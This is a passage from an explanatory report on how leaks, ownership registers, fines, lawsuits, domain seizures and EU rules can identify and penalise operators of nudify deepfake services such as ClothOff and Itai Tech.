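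Mossack Fonseca rarely dealt with owners directly. A banker, lawyer or accountant would order a company for a client, and the firm often relied on that intermediary to vouch for the client's identity. When the firm finally asked for names and documents, some intermediaries couldn't supply them. One Swiss adviser, who acted for 80 of the firm's companies, replied that the client had disappeared.

The firm's lawyer told ICIJ's partners that the firm's "clients" were the intermediaries, not the owners, and that the firm had always known what it was required to know about owners. Some of the firm's ignorance about owners may have been legal, because British Virgin Islands law at the time let agents rely on intermediaries abroad to check owners' identities, according to EuroLatamLex's *Panama Papers*. But a senior director of the firm wrote in an internal email that the practice "could be considered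 a breach" of the law in the Seychelles. Auditors there later found that the firm's local office had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations.

The *Global Shell Games* experiment measured whether agents ask new clients for identity documents. Mossack Fonseca's records reveal a different weakness, which is that an agent can comply with a rule on paper while only an intermediary at another firm in another country knows who the owner is. Police who ask the agent for a name then have to start again with the intermediary.

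One firm's records can't establish how often providers don't know their customers. Dawn's *What is the Pandora Papers?* reports that the Pandora files, which came from 14 firms, also show that providers sometimes don't know them, but no comparable percentage exists for those firms.

### Taxes and prosecutions

Governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion in taxes and fines as a direct result of the Panama Papers, according to ICIJ's *Ten years after the Panama Papers, enablers and tax cheats are still* (2026). Sweden, France and Spain account for nearly half of it. Figures that ICIJ collected from tax authorities show that the money came in slowly.

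| Country | Recovered by 2021 | Latest figure in ICIJ's 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | $19.3 million | $237 million |
| France | About $142 million | $208 million |
| Belgium | $18.5 million | $42.2 million |
| Netherlands | About $14 million | $30.6 million |
| New Zealand | $0.4 million | $8 million |

These five countries added about $330 million between the two counts, but the overall total did not rise above the 2021 figure of $1.36 billion, reported in ICIJ's *Panama Papers revenue recovery reaches $1.36 billion as investigations continue*. Some authorities had since corrected their figures downwards, which must have removed at least $300 million.

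IFC Review's *Panama Papers leak has led to nearly $2B in recouped taxes for* gives a higher total of $1.86 billion, based on reports from two dozen tax agencies. ICIJ uses the lower figure when an authority gives a range and leaves out money that a government only expects to collect, which may explain part of the difference. Many governments keep no such records, and American authorities never shared any, so the true total could be higher than either count.

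Later leaks have brought in much less money so far. Tax authorities in seven countries told ICIJ's partners that they had recovered at least $76.4 million after the Pandora Papers and the 2017 Paradise Papers. Two-thirds of that came from Spain, where officials investigated only 38 taxpayers.

Criminal cases against the people who ran the business have been slower and less successful. In 2024 a Panamanian court acquitted 28 people, including one of Mossack Fonseca's founders, of money laundering. In March 2026 a former partner of the firm went on trial in Cologne. Prosecutors link him to about €13 million in tax lost through 50 offshore companies. He denied founding a criminal organisation but admitted aiding and abetting tax evasion.

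Tax offices could bill many of the people in the files because those people lived in the country that was owed the tax. A victim of a nudify service lacks this advantage, since a leak that names an operator in Minsk doesn't give a court in New Jersey the same power. The operator's own tax office might be able to use the leak, though.

### What exposure cost listed companies

The amount of tax recovered measures only what governments gained. In *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2016) estimated what exposure cost the companies involved. They took the names of executives and board members at listed companies worldwide and their subsidiaries, then looked for connections to the offshore companies in the Panama Papers. They found 338 listed firms that had used Mossack Fonseca's companies.

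The researchers found that shares in the exposed firms fell by 0.9% relative to those of other firms around the time of the leak. The loss came to $174 billion, or about $500 million per firm.

The direction of the change is informative because secret companies can help or hurt shareholders. If a firm uses them to pay bribes or avoid tax, exposure should reduce its future profits and its share price. If managers use them to steal from the firm, exposure should make theft harder and raise the price. In a summary for investors, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume report signs of both. Firms that did business in countries with a reputation for corruption lost more than others, as did firms that avoided tax, while badly governed firms gained.

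Share-price studies of this kind may overstate losses. *Financial Crime and Punishment*, a working paper that combines 480 estimates from 111 studies, concludes that published estimates of losses after financial crimes are disclosed seem to be more than three times too large. If the same were true here, the fall would be less than 0.3%. But many firms in the Panama Papers had committed no crime, so the correction may not apply.

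The change in the firms' behaviour doesn't depend on share prices, so it is better evidence that exposure matters. After the leak, the exposed firms avoided less tax, and their sales in places seen as corrupt fell by 5–6% compared with other firms. Listed companies have shareholders, auditors and regulators who react to bad news. The operator of a nudify service usually has none of these, so exposure may change its behaviour less.

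### OpenLux, an investigation without a leak

Reporters can sometimes get similar results from an open register. Before Luxembourg restricted access to its ownership register, the French newspaper Le Monde used software to copy 3.3 million records from the register's website. The OpenLux investigation, published in February 2021, was based on this copy.

The website let visitors search by company but not by person, so a reporter who wanted to know what a suspected criminal owned had to guess the company's name first. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) processed Le Monde's copy of the data so that journalists could search it by person. The copy covered 117,424 people, according to OCCRP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, including some administrators of companies that had listed no owner.

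OCCRP's *Shedding Light on Big Secrets in Tiny Luxembourg* (2021) reports that an arms dealer at the centre of a French corruption scandal and several members of the 'Ndrangheta, an Italian mafia, appeared in Luxembourg's register under their own names. Some may have filed truthfully because the register could not be searched by person and they expected nobody to find them.

For almost a third of all companies, the register listed administrators instead of owners. Le Monde calculated that only 52% of companies had reported a real owner, while the authorities put the figure at about 88%. The gap is probably due to how each counted the roughly 40,000 companies that had no owner above the 25% threshold and so had nobody to report. Counting them as compliant would raise Le Monde's figure to over 80%.

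Some declared owners also looked like nominees. Press reports had named the Saudi crown prince as the owner of the company behind a $300 million house near Paris, but the register listed three Saudis close to him. The register could not show whether those three made the decisions, though an agent's emails might have. Its 59 staff were responsible for more than 120,000 companies and were unlikely to find out.

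OCCRP's *Luxembourg Denounces ‘OpenLux’ Investigations* (2021) reports that Luxembourg's government rejected the findings, saying that it complied with all EU and international rules. It also quotes Markus Meinzer of the Tax Justice Network, who stressed that OpenLux was "not a leak from a shady service provider" but public data that the government had made awkward to use. Other researchers could therefore repeat and check the work, and no insider had to take a risk. The reporters' main improvement was to make the data searchable by person, which any registrar could do.

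### The ClothOff files

The Panama and Pandora Papers are about wealth and tax, but there has also been a smaller leak about ClothOff. In 2025 the German magazine Der Spiegel published an investigation based on information from a former ClothOff employee and on a database accidentally left open on the internet. Belanger (2025) describes the investigation's findings in *Nudify app’s plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica.

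Bellingcat had studied ClothOff from the outside, through footers, servers and company registers. The former employee, who had access to internal company information, put ClothOff's annual budget at around $3.5 million. Someone who called himself Elias and claimed to be ClothOff's spokesperson disputed a figure of $3 million. The two figures may be the same sum in different currencies, since €3 million was worth about $3.5 million at the time.

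If the former employee is right, ClothOff is large for its trade, with a budget more than eight times the average revenue of the sites in Indicator's audit, even at the top of the revenue estimate. But the budget figure comes from one anonymous person who has left the business and may have a grudge against it.

The former employee also said that the operators had "bought up an entire network of nudify apps". Der Spiegel found evidence that ClothOff owned at least ten other services, with monthly views ranging from hundreds of thousands to several million. Brands that were separate in 2023 might therefore have had the same owner by 2025, which could help explain why investigators disagreed about whether ClothOff, Undress and similar brands had one operator or several. A company register would show such a purchase only if the buyer took over the company, not if they bought just the web address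 and software.

The former employee said that everyone at ClothOff worked in former Soviet countries. The internal messages that Der Spiegel reviewed were in Russian, and the site's email provider was based in Russia. These clues support one another, but they fit too many people to show who owns the service. They fit the siblings in Belarus whom the Guardian identified, and they might also fit the Latvian and Ukrainian residents whom Bellingcat found in Britain's register.

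The open database was more specific and appeared to expose four people at the centre of the operation. Elias denied knowing any of them and said a non-disclosure agreement prevented him from discussing the team further. Soon after Der Spiegel got in touch, ClothOff took the database offline. The removal is a good sign that the database belonged to ClothOff, since an impostor would have had no reason to react and ClothOff could not have removed a stranger's files. It doesn't show whether the four people own the business, manage it or only work for it.

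The documents included a marketing plan for Germany, with similar campaigns to follow in Britain, France and Spain. It called for naked images of well-known influencers, singers and actresses, under the slogan "you choose who you want to undress". The plan targeted men aged 16 to 35. The former employee said most of the marketing money went on posts in Telegram channels, sex forums on Reddit and 4chan. Some of the celebrities named in the plan told Der Spiegel they had never agreed to this.

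Elias denied that ClothOff meant to use celebrities and said it "forbids the use of photos of people without their consent". He also denied that anyone could use it on images of minors. One user told Der Spiegel that the service first refused his picture of a singer because she looked like she might be underage, then accepted it a few days later.

The marketing plan could help a victim more than the operator's name, because it is evidence of what the company's managers intended, which ownership registers don't contain. An operator who says that only users break the law would have trouble explaining a plan to advertise with fake nudes of women who never consented.

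### Errors, forgeries and bystanders

Investigators cannot count on a leak to cover the company they are tracing. O'Donovan and colleagues cite estimates that Mossack Fonseca had 5–10% of the world market for shell companies. If an operator had picked an agent at random, weighted by market share, the company would have had at least a 90% chance of not appearing in the Panama Papers. Leaks also do not come from a random selection of agents, since they depend on an unhappy employee or a poorly protected computer.

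A genuine document can contain a false statement. After the Panama Papers, a banker wrote to Mossack Fonseca's Luxembourg office that his name appeared in the published data, although he had never been involved with an offshore company or let anyone use his name. If he was right, the leak reproduced somebody else's mistake or lie, much as ClothOff's footer may have misused BS Europe's name. The firm's employees also suggested that an accountant in Uruguay write a document by hand and backdate it, to suggest that they had known a company's owner all along. He refused, reportedly because a handwriting expert would detect the backdating, but if he had agreed, a later leak would have included an authentic copy of a false record.

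Leaked documents can also be outright forgeries. Reporters can check them against public records and ask the people named about the claims. Open registers make leaks more useful because a leaked company number, address or date is harder to dismiss when it matches an official filing. But the match is weak evidence if a forger could have copied the details from the register.

Anyone who relies on a leaked document in court may have to prove where it came from, and an anonymous source can't easily testify. Leaks are often more useful for working out which records to request. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office told one of ICIJ's partners that many of the journalists' findings had been "the starting point for a more detailed evaluation by the authorities". In the ClothOff case, police could use the four names to ask banks, hosts and email providers for records they can authenticate.

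Leaks also expose people who have done nothing wrong. A leaked passport or bank statement may reveal a law-abiding client's home address, exact date of birth and finances. A leak from a nudify service could be worse, because its files may include the photos customers uploaded. Journalists who receive such files have to protect the victims as well as their source.

The source may be in danger too. John Doe, the pseudonymous source of the Panama Papers, told Der Spiegel that the Russian government "wants me dead" (The Moscow Times, *Panama Papers Whistleblower Says Russia Wants Me Dead*, 2022). He still feared for his life ten years after the papers' publication.

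### What could become routine

Leaks have shown that agents often don't know who owns the companies they handle, but governments can require them to find out. Panama now obliges law firms to identify and verify the ultimate owner behind a company. The British Virgin Islands passed a law in 2017 that makes agents report owners to the authorities. Under these rules, agents can no longer use the excuse that their client is only the intermediary, but a registrar still has to check that they comply.

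That check could be cheap, because a small sample would be enough. Suppose a regulator had picked five of Mossack Fonseca's British Virgin Islands companies at random and asked who owned them. The firm didn't know the owners of at least 70% of these companies, so the chance that it could have named all five was no more than about 1 in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002). Inspectors would need the answers the same day, since an agent with a month to prepare could get names from its intermediaries or backdate a form. Requiring agents to file a copy of the owner's documents before the company is formed would make backdating harder still. A sample like this would detect missing names much more easily than it would detect nominees standing in for the real owners.

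Paying whistleblowers a share of what the authorities collect could bring out evidence about who really gives the orders. With a 20% share, a former employee would receive $700,000 if the authorities recovered a sum equal to one year of ClothOff's alleged budget. An insider who goes to the authorities can also answer questions about the documents, and the authorities can use their legal powers to get the originals from a bank or hosting provider.

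A share of the operator's money is worth little as an offer if that money is out of reach. A fixed payment for information that identifies an operator would avoid this, but it might attract false accusations, so the authorities would need to confirm the information before paying. Money may not be the main obstacle. Someone who helped to run a nudify service could face charges, and might need a promise of leniency and protection from former colleagues before handing over anything.

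## Whether naming an operator leads to a penalty

Identifying an operator through a register, a leak or a bank helps a victim only if someone can then make the operator pay or stop. Three efforts have tested this: Ofcom's fines under Britain's online safety law, San Francisco's lawsuit against nudify sites, and a New Jersey teenager's lawsuit over ClothOff. Itai Tech, a target of the first two, has responded very differently to each.

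### Itai Tech pays a fine

Bellingcat had found Itai Tech's name in the footers of Undress and Nudify sites. On 9 May 2025 Ofcom began investigating the company over one nudify site, Undress.cc, according to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025). The Online Safety Act requires pornography providers to keep children out with effective age checks, and the site appeared to have none. In June Ofcom sent the company a formal demand for information and got no reply. In September Ofcom issued a provisional decision against Itai Tech, which then supplied the information.

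On 20 November 2025 Ofcom fined the company £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for ignoring the demand. Itai Tech paid the fines and blocked visitors with British internet addresses. Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026, just over eight months after opening it.

Ofcom's case notices name the company but no person. Because Ofcom fined the company, it didn't have to decide whether the owner on the register ran the site or had only lent her name. That probably made the case simpler, but whoever gave the orders went unpunished, unless the fine came out of their money.

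Itai Tech was fined for letting children see pornography, not for making fake nudes of real people. It could have met this duty by checking every visitor's age and letting adults keep using the site. The block on British visitors does more for potential victims, because a British schoolboy can no longer simply open the site. But he can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes him appear to be in another country, and users elsewhere can still upload a British woman's photo.

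The £55,000 fine is about $72,000, or 17% of the average yearly revenue of the nudify sites in Indicator's audit, using the top of its revenue estimate. Itai Tech's revenue is unknown, but a fine of that size would hurt an average site without closing it.

### How much Ofcom has collected

By spring 2026, Ofcom had reportedly received less than 2% of about £3 million in online safety fines on six companies, all of it from Itai Tech. Hoddinott and Storey reported the figures for the British radio station LBC in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*. Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, explained that two of the six penalties were interim ones in wider investigations and two others were not yet due. Of the two final penalties past their deadline, Itai Tech had paid one, and AVS Group, a pornography company, had not paid the other. Ofcom had collected about 5% of the total for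 those two.

AVS runs at least 18 pornography sites. It owed £1 million for missing age checks, £50,000 for ignoring demands for information, and daily penalties of £8,000 and £18,000, according to MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* (2026). But it had brought in the age checks that Ofcom wanted, and Cater said Ofcom measures success by such changes, not by the money it recovers. That is a reasonable measure for a law meant to keep children away from pornography, but it is less useful for a nudify service, which can check its customers' ages and still harm the people in the photos.

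Ofcom went on to impose larger fines. From April 2025 to June 2026 it fined nine companies a total of £6.1 million, all of them outside Britain or with no stated location, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), an August reply to a member of the public. Ofcom refused to say how much it had recovered, citing a law against disclosing information about particular businesses. In September it fined another pornography provider £730,000, and that company also introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026).

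Ofcom's head of online safety gave the total for fines in an October letter to a House of Lords committee. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, counts 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, so the share collected was still less than 2%.

If the £135,000 includes Itai Tech's £55,000, the second provider paid £80,000. The nine providers that had not paid owed an average of more than £760,000. The two that paid may have found their smaller penalties cheaper to settle than to fight. Griffiths does not name the second provider, so it is unclear whether it was also British.

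Some of the unpaid fines were recent. The law gives companies at least 28 days to pay, so the September fine could not have fallen due before 2 October, four days before the letter. Companies that don't pay may still change their behaviour. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee on 20 October that four of the offending sites had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged, according to the political website Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

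### Collecting a debt in another country

When a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment confirming the debt and send bailiffs to seize and sell property. Ofcom explains that if the assets are in another country, it often has to work with foreign police and private specialists to find people and property it can act against. It also has to identify someone it can serve with the court papers, and a court in that country has to recognise the British judgment. An accurate ownership register could help Ofcom find people and assets, but not persuade the foreign court.

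Ofcom can find 4chan, the American message board where users have shared deepfake tools, but can't make it pay its £520,000 fine. The site's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied to a renewed demand for payment with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan had also sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. The judge dismissed the case but commented on whether Ofcom could collect in the United States. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as writing that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne concludes that Ofcom can't enforce the act in America. He has an obvious interest in that reading, and the judge's comments do not bind other courts. But Dawes conceded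 that if foreign courts interfere, Ofcom may have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money".

For nudify services, the comment about penalties probably matters more. A company that makes fake nudes of real people has a weaker free-speech defence than a message board, but the rule against collecting another government's penalties applies regardless of what the company did. A British fine on Sol Ecom in Florida might therefore be as hard to collect as the one on 4chan. Damages owed to a victim are usually compensation rather than a penalty, so a British victim with a court judgment could have a better chance of collecting in America than Ofcom would.

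Members of Congress have proposed going further with two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act. Both would let Americans sue foreign regulators whose orders target them, according to Byrne, who supports the GRANITE Act. If either became law, a regulator like Ofcom would face some legal risk each time it fined an American company.

### San Francisco's lawsuit

San Francisco's amended complaint names ten defendants: five companies, including Itai Tech, and five individuals. Briver, a New Mexico company that the city accused of running two nudify sites, was the first to settle. In May 2025 a court approved a settlement in which Briver agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties. The settlement also permanently bans the company and its owners from operating websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography, the San Francisco City Attorney announced. Because the ban covers the owners,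 it would still apply if they closed Briver and opened a similar site under another name, but to enforce it the city would have to find out that they were behind the new site.

David Chiu, the city attorney, told Mantzarlis that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants, and that Briver and one individual had settled. The city expected default judgments against at least three companies: Itai Tech and the Estonian firms Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. It was still trying to serve one individual, 11 months after adding that person to the complaint. Chiu did not mention Sol Ecom, which the city believes runs ClothOff, in his summary.

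The results so far seem to depend on where the defendants are. Of the two defendants who settled, Briver is American and the other is probably the Illinois resident, since the one the city could not serve is probably the China resident. The three companies likely to default are all in Britain or Estonia, whose open registers make companies comparatively easy to look up. The city could find and serve these companies, but could not make them take part in the case.

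Eleven sites had closed by then, at least in California, only one more than in June 2025. The city credits its lawsuit and investigation for the closures, but says some domain registrars and registries also helped take sites down. Some closures may therefore have had little to do with whether the city had identified or served the owner. A site that is unavailable only in California is still open to users elsewhere, including those who upload photos of Californians.

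### Why the same company paid one bill and ignored another

Itai Tech's register entry was equally available to Ofcom and San Francisco, so the company's different responses to them can't be due to how easily each could identify its listed owner. One likely reason is that British courts have power over a British company. If Itai Tech had not paid, Ofcom could have pursued any assets it had in Britain. But English courts generally won't enforce a foreign judgment against a company that wasn't present in the foreign country and didn't take part in the case, and they don't collect penalties for foreign governments. A lawyer might well have advised Itai Tech to stay out of the San Francisco case, because defending it could have made an American judgment easier to enforce.

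The two authorities also wanted different things. Ofcom wanted a modest fine and age checks, and it closed the case after Itai Tech withdrew from a single country. San Francisco wants the sites shut down, a permanent ban on similar ones and civil penalties. A profitable company could sensibly pay £55,000 to close the first case and refuse to help with the second, which might end its business.

One company's case isn't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered more. The payment also doesn't prove that British registration makes operators obey, since an operator who expected trouble from Ofcom could have used a foreign company from the start.

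A default judgment could still be useful in the United States. A registrar, web host or payment firm that has ignored a letter from the city may act on a court order, and an American firm can't easily claim to be outside the court's jurisdiction. If such firms complied, the judgment would hurt Itai Tech by cutting it off from its suppliers, even if the city never collected any money.

### Serving papers on ClothOff's alleged operators

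Before suing ClothOff, the New Jersey plaintiff's lawyers sued over the use of the service, hoping to learn what had happened and which of her images the users had altered. Her lawyer Shane Vogt told Indicator that people refused to answer questions that might incriminate them, because the claims relied partly on federal child pornography laws. A victim may learn little about an operator by suing its customers.

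Her second lawsuit, filed in October 2025, is against the British Virgin Islands company and the two siblings in Belarus who she alleges are behind ClothOff. She asks the court to remove the site from the internet and delete its content, according to New Jersey 101.5. Indicator expected the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle, because it makes them hard to serve. Press reports since then have described no ruling and no answer from any defendant.

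Serving the company may be easier, since every British Virgin Islands company must have a registered agent in the territory who can receive documents. The siblings are harder to reach. An international treaty, the Hague Service Convention, sets out how to deliver court papers abroad, usually through an official body in the other country. If that body is slow or uncooperative, the lawsuit is delayed.

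American judges can sometimes approve a quicker way to serve a foreign defendant. Fox Rothschild's *Federal court approves email and website service on foreign defendant* describes a case in the New Jersey federal court also handling the ClothOff lawsuit. The judge first refused to allow service by email because the plaintiff had presented too few facts. The plaintiff tried again with evidence that another court had allowed the same method against the same defendant. The judge then agreed, because nobody could confirm the defendant's true address in China despite a reasonable search. The court considers whether a treaty forbids the method, whether it is likely to reach the defendant, and whether the plaintiff tried in good faith to use the ordinary method.

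Courts elsewhere may be stricter about email service. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states rejected email service on defendants in China, in a case over the children's brand Baby Shark. *Second Circuit Rejects Email Service on Chinese Defendants* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that plaintiffs will spend far more time and money going through China's Ministry of Justice, and will drop some defendants who aren't worth the effort. The ruling does not bind courts in New Jersey, but the siblings' lawyers could cite it if they ever appeared in court.

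These rules limit how much an address on a register helps the plaintiff. The treaty applies when she knows where the defendant is, so a confirmed address in Minsk could commit her to the slow official route. If she has searched the registers and found no address, she has a better argument for using email. A false address could be worst, because she may spend months on it before she can show that it is false.

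If the siblings are served and never respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment. A court in Belarus may not enforce it, but American suppliers might act on it, as they might in San Francisco's case.

Unlike civil claimants, the authorities can arrest a suspect. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* describes a Ukrainian developer who ran a website that used AI to fake identity documents. A federal judge in Manhattan decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough punishment. His case shows that American courts can punish a foreign operator of an abusive AI service, but only after the authorities have him in custody. An operator who stays in a country that won't extradite him can avoid punishment even if he has been publicly identified.

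### Seizing web addresses

Police don't need an owner's name to seize a web address, because the warrant is for the property. In June 2026 the US Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations obtained warrants to seize CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which published fake nude and sexual images of famous women. Visitors now see a law enforcement notice. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that prosecutors called this the first seizure of web addresses under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing such images without consent.

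French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on 10 June and accused him of being one of CFake's administrators. Italian cyber police had alerted the Americans to the site and shared evidence with France under an international cybercrime treaty. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and 200,000 user accounts. TechSpot's account of the investigation does not mention a company or an ownership register. An administrator may be only one of several people behind a site, and an arrest may not lead to a conviction.

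New York's seizure in September was larger but has led to less action against individuals so far. The Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized 12 websites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, mostly celebrities and other public figures. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that the sites' users and operators are under investigation but mentions no charges. Bragg said his office can act against any such website "accessible from Manhattan", which would cover nearly every site on the open internet.

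| Action | Whose name it required | Result | Action against a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's fine on Itai Tech | The company's | £55,000 paid; British users blocked | None announced |
| San Francisco's settlement with Briver | The company's | $100,000 in penalties agreed; a permanent ban | The ban covers the company's owners |
| US seizure, June 2026 | Nobody's | Two web addresses seized | An alleged administrator arrested in France |
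| New York's seizure, September 2026 | Nobody's | 12 sites seized | Investigation; no charges reported |

The seized sites were galleries of finished images, and the same method is less certain to work against a nudify service. The Take It Down Act punishes publication, but a nudify service may deliver its image only to the customer who ordered it. The act lets prosecutors seize property used to facilitate a violation, so they could argue that the service helped the customer publish the image. Their case would probably be easier to make if the service advertised with fake nudes, as ClothOff allegedly planned to do in Germany.

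The act has already led to severe punishment for a user. Cole reports that in September 2026 a court sentenced the first man convicted under it to 15 years. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. He had also threatened victims with violence, so his sentence is weak evidence of what someone who only sold the tool would face.

Seizing an address does not remove the software behind it. American authorities can readily seize an address ending in .com, because an American company runs that ending, but they usually need foreign help when the ending is run from another country. Losing one of its many addresses would inconvenience ClothOff's operator for a few days, but if all of them were seized at once, the business could lose many of the customers who visit directly.

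### Blocking a site in one country

In the most serious cases, when a site keeps breaking the rules, Ofcom can ask a British court for "business disruption measures". The court can order internet providers to block the site in Britain, or order other firms to cut off services that help it earn money there. Neither order requires the operator to cooperate or Ofcom to know who owns the company. But the orders don't affect users in other countries, and people in Britain can get around a block with a VPN.

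Ofcom can seek an order only if the service is still breaking its duties under the act, so an unpaid fine alone is not enough. A foreign nudify service can therefore avoid an order by blocking British users, even if it ignores the fine, which makes leaving without paying the cheapest response. In his October letter, Griffiths suggests that Parliament allow orders for non-payment alone, and against services that have blocked British users or gone offline but could easily return. He does not mention in the letter any order that Ofcom has already obtained.

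Another of his suggestions would probably matter more for nudify services. Griffiths wants the law to state clearly that an order can expand to cover copies of a site without another court hearing. Without that, an operator with dozens of spare addresses could stay ahead of a court that blocks them one at a time. Ofcom also wants to obtain urgent interim orders on less evidence, since it currently needs almost as much for these as for full orders.

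Byrne objects that broader powers would amount to censorship of the British public and says Parliament rejected such powers when it passed the act. Blocking a site before an investigation ends does increase the risk of blocking a lawful one, and an operator abroad may not appear in court to point out the mistake. That risk is greater for a message board with millions of posts on many subjects than for a website whose only function is to undress people in photographs.

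### A representative in the EU

Article 13 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative inside the EU to deal with the authorities. The duty applies to intermediary services, such as hosts and online platforms, that offer their services in the EU but have no establishment there. The company must publish the representative's name, postal address, email address and phone number. Authorities can send orders to the representative and can hold the representative liable if the company breaks the act. Small companies are not exempt. If a company appoints nobody, any member state can take action against it.

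It is unclear whether a nudify service counts as an intermediary. The act covers hosts, which store information their users provide. A service that keeps customers' photos or lets them share a gallery of results fits that description fairly well. The operator of a service that deletes each photo after a few minutes could argue that it stores nothing for its customers and that the fake image is its own product. If that argument succeeded, the operator would avoid this duty but could also lose the act's liability protection for hosts.

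The EU's AI Act also requires some foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but this probably doesn't cover most nudify services. One duty applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The other applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The typical nudify operator instead adapts a freely available image model for a single purpose.

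Neither law requires the company to name its beneficial owner. The Digital Services Act requires the representative's details, and under the AI Act the representative must keep the contact details of the provider, which can be a shell company. This arrangement helps regulators more than victims, because the representative's job under the Digital Services Act is to answer to the authorities, not to accept papers in private lawsuits.

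Liability could still make representatives careful. A professional firm that might have to answer for its client's violations has good reason to ask who the client is and to refuse a nudify service. An operator could instead appoint nobody, or pay an acquaintance to take the role, just as operators can hire nominee directors. Failing to appoint anyone would at least be easy to prove, since a regulator, app store or payment firm wouldn't need to know who owns the site to see that it lists no representative.
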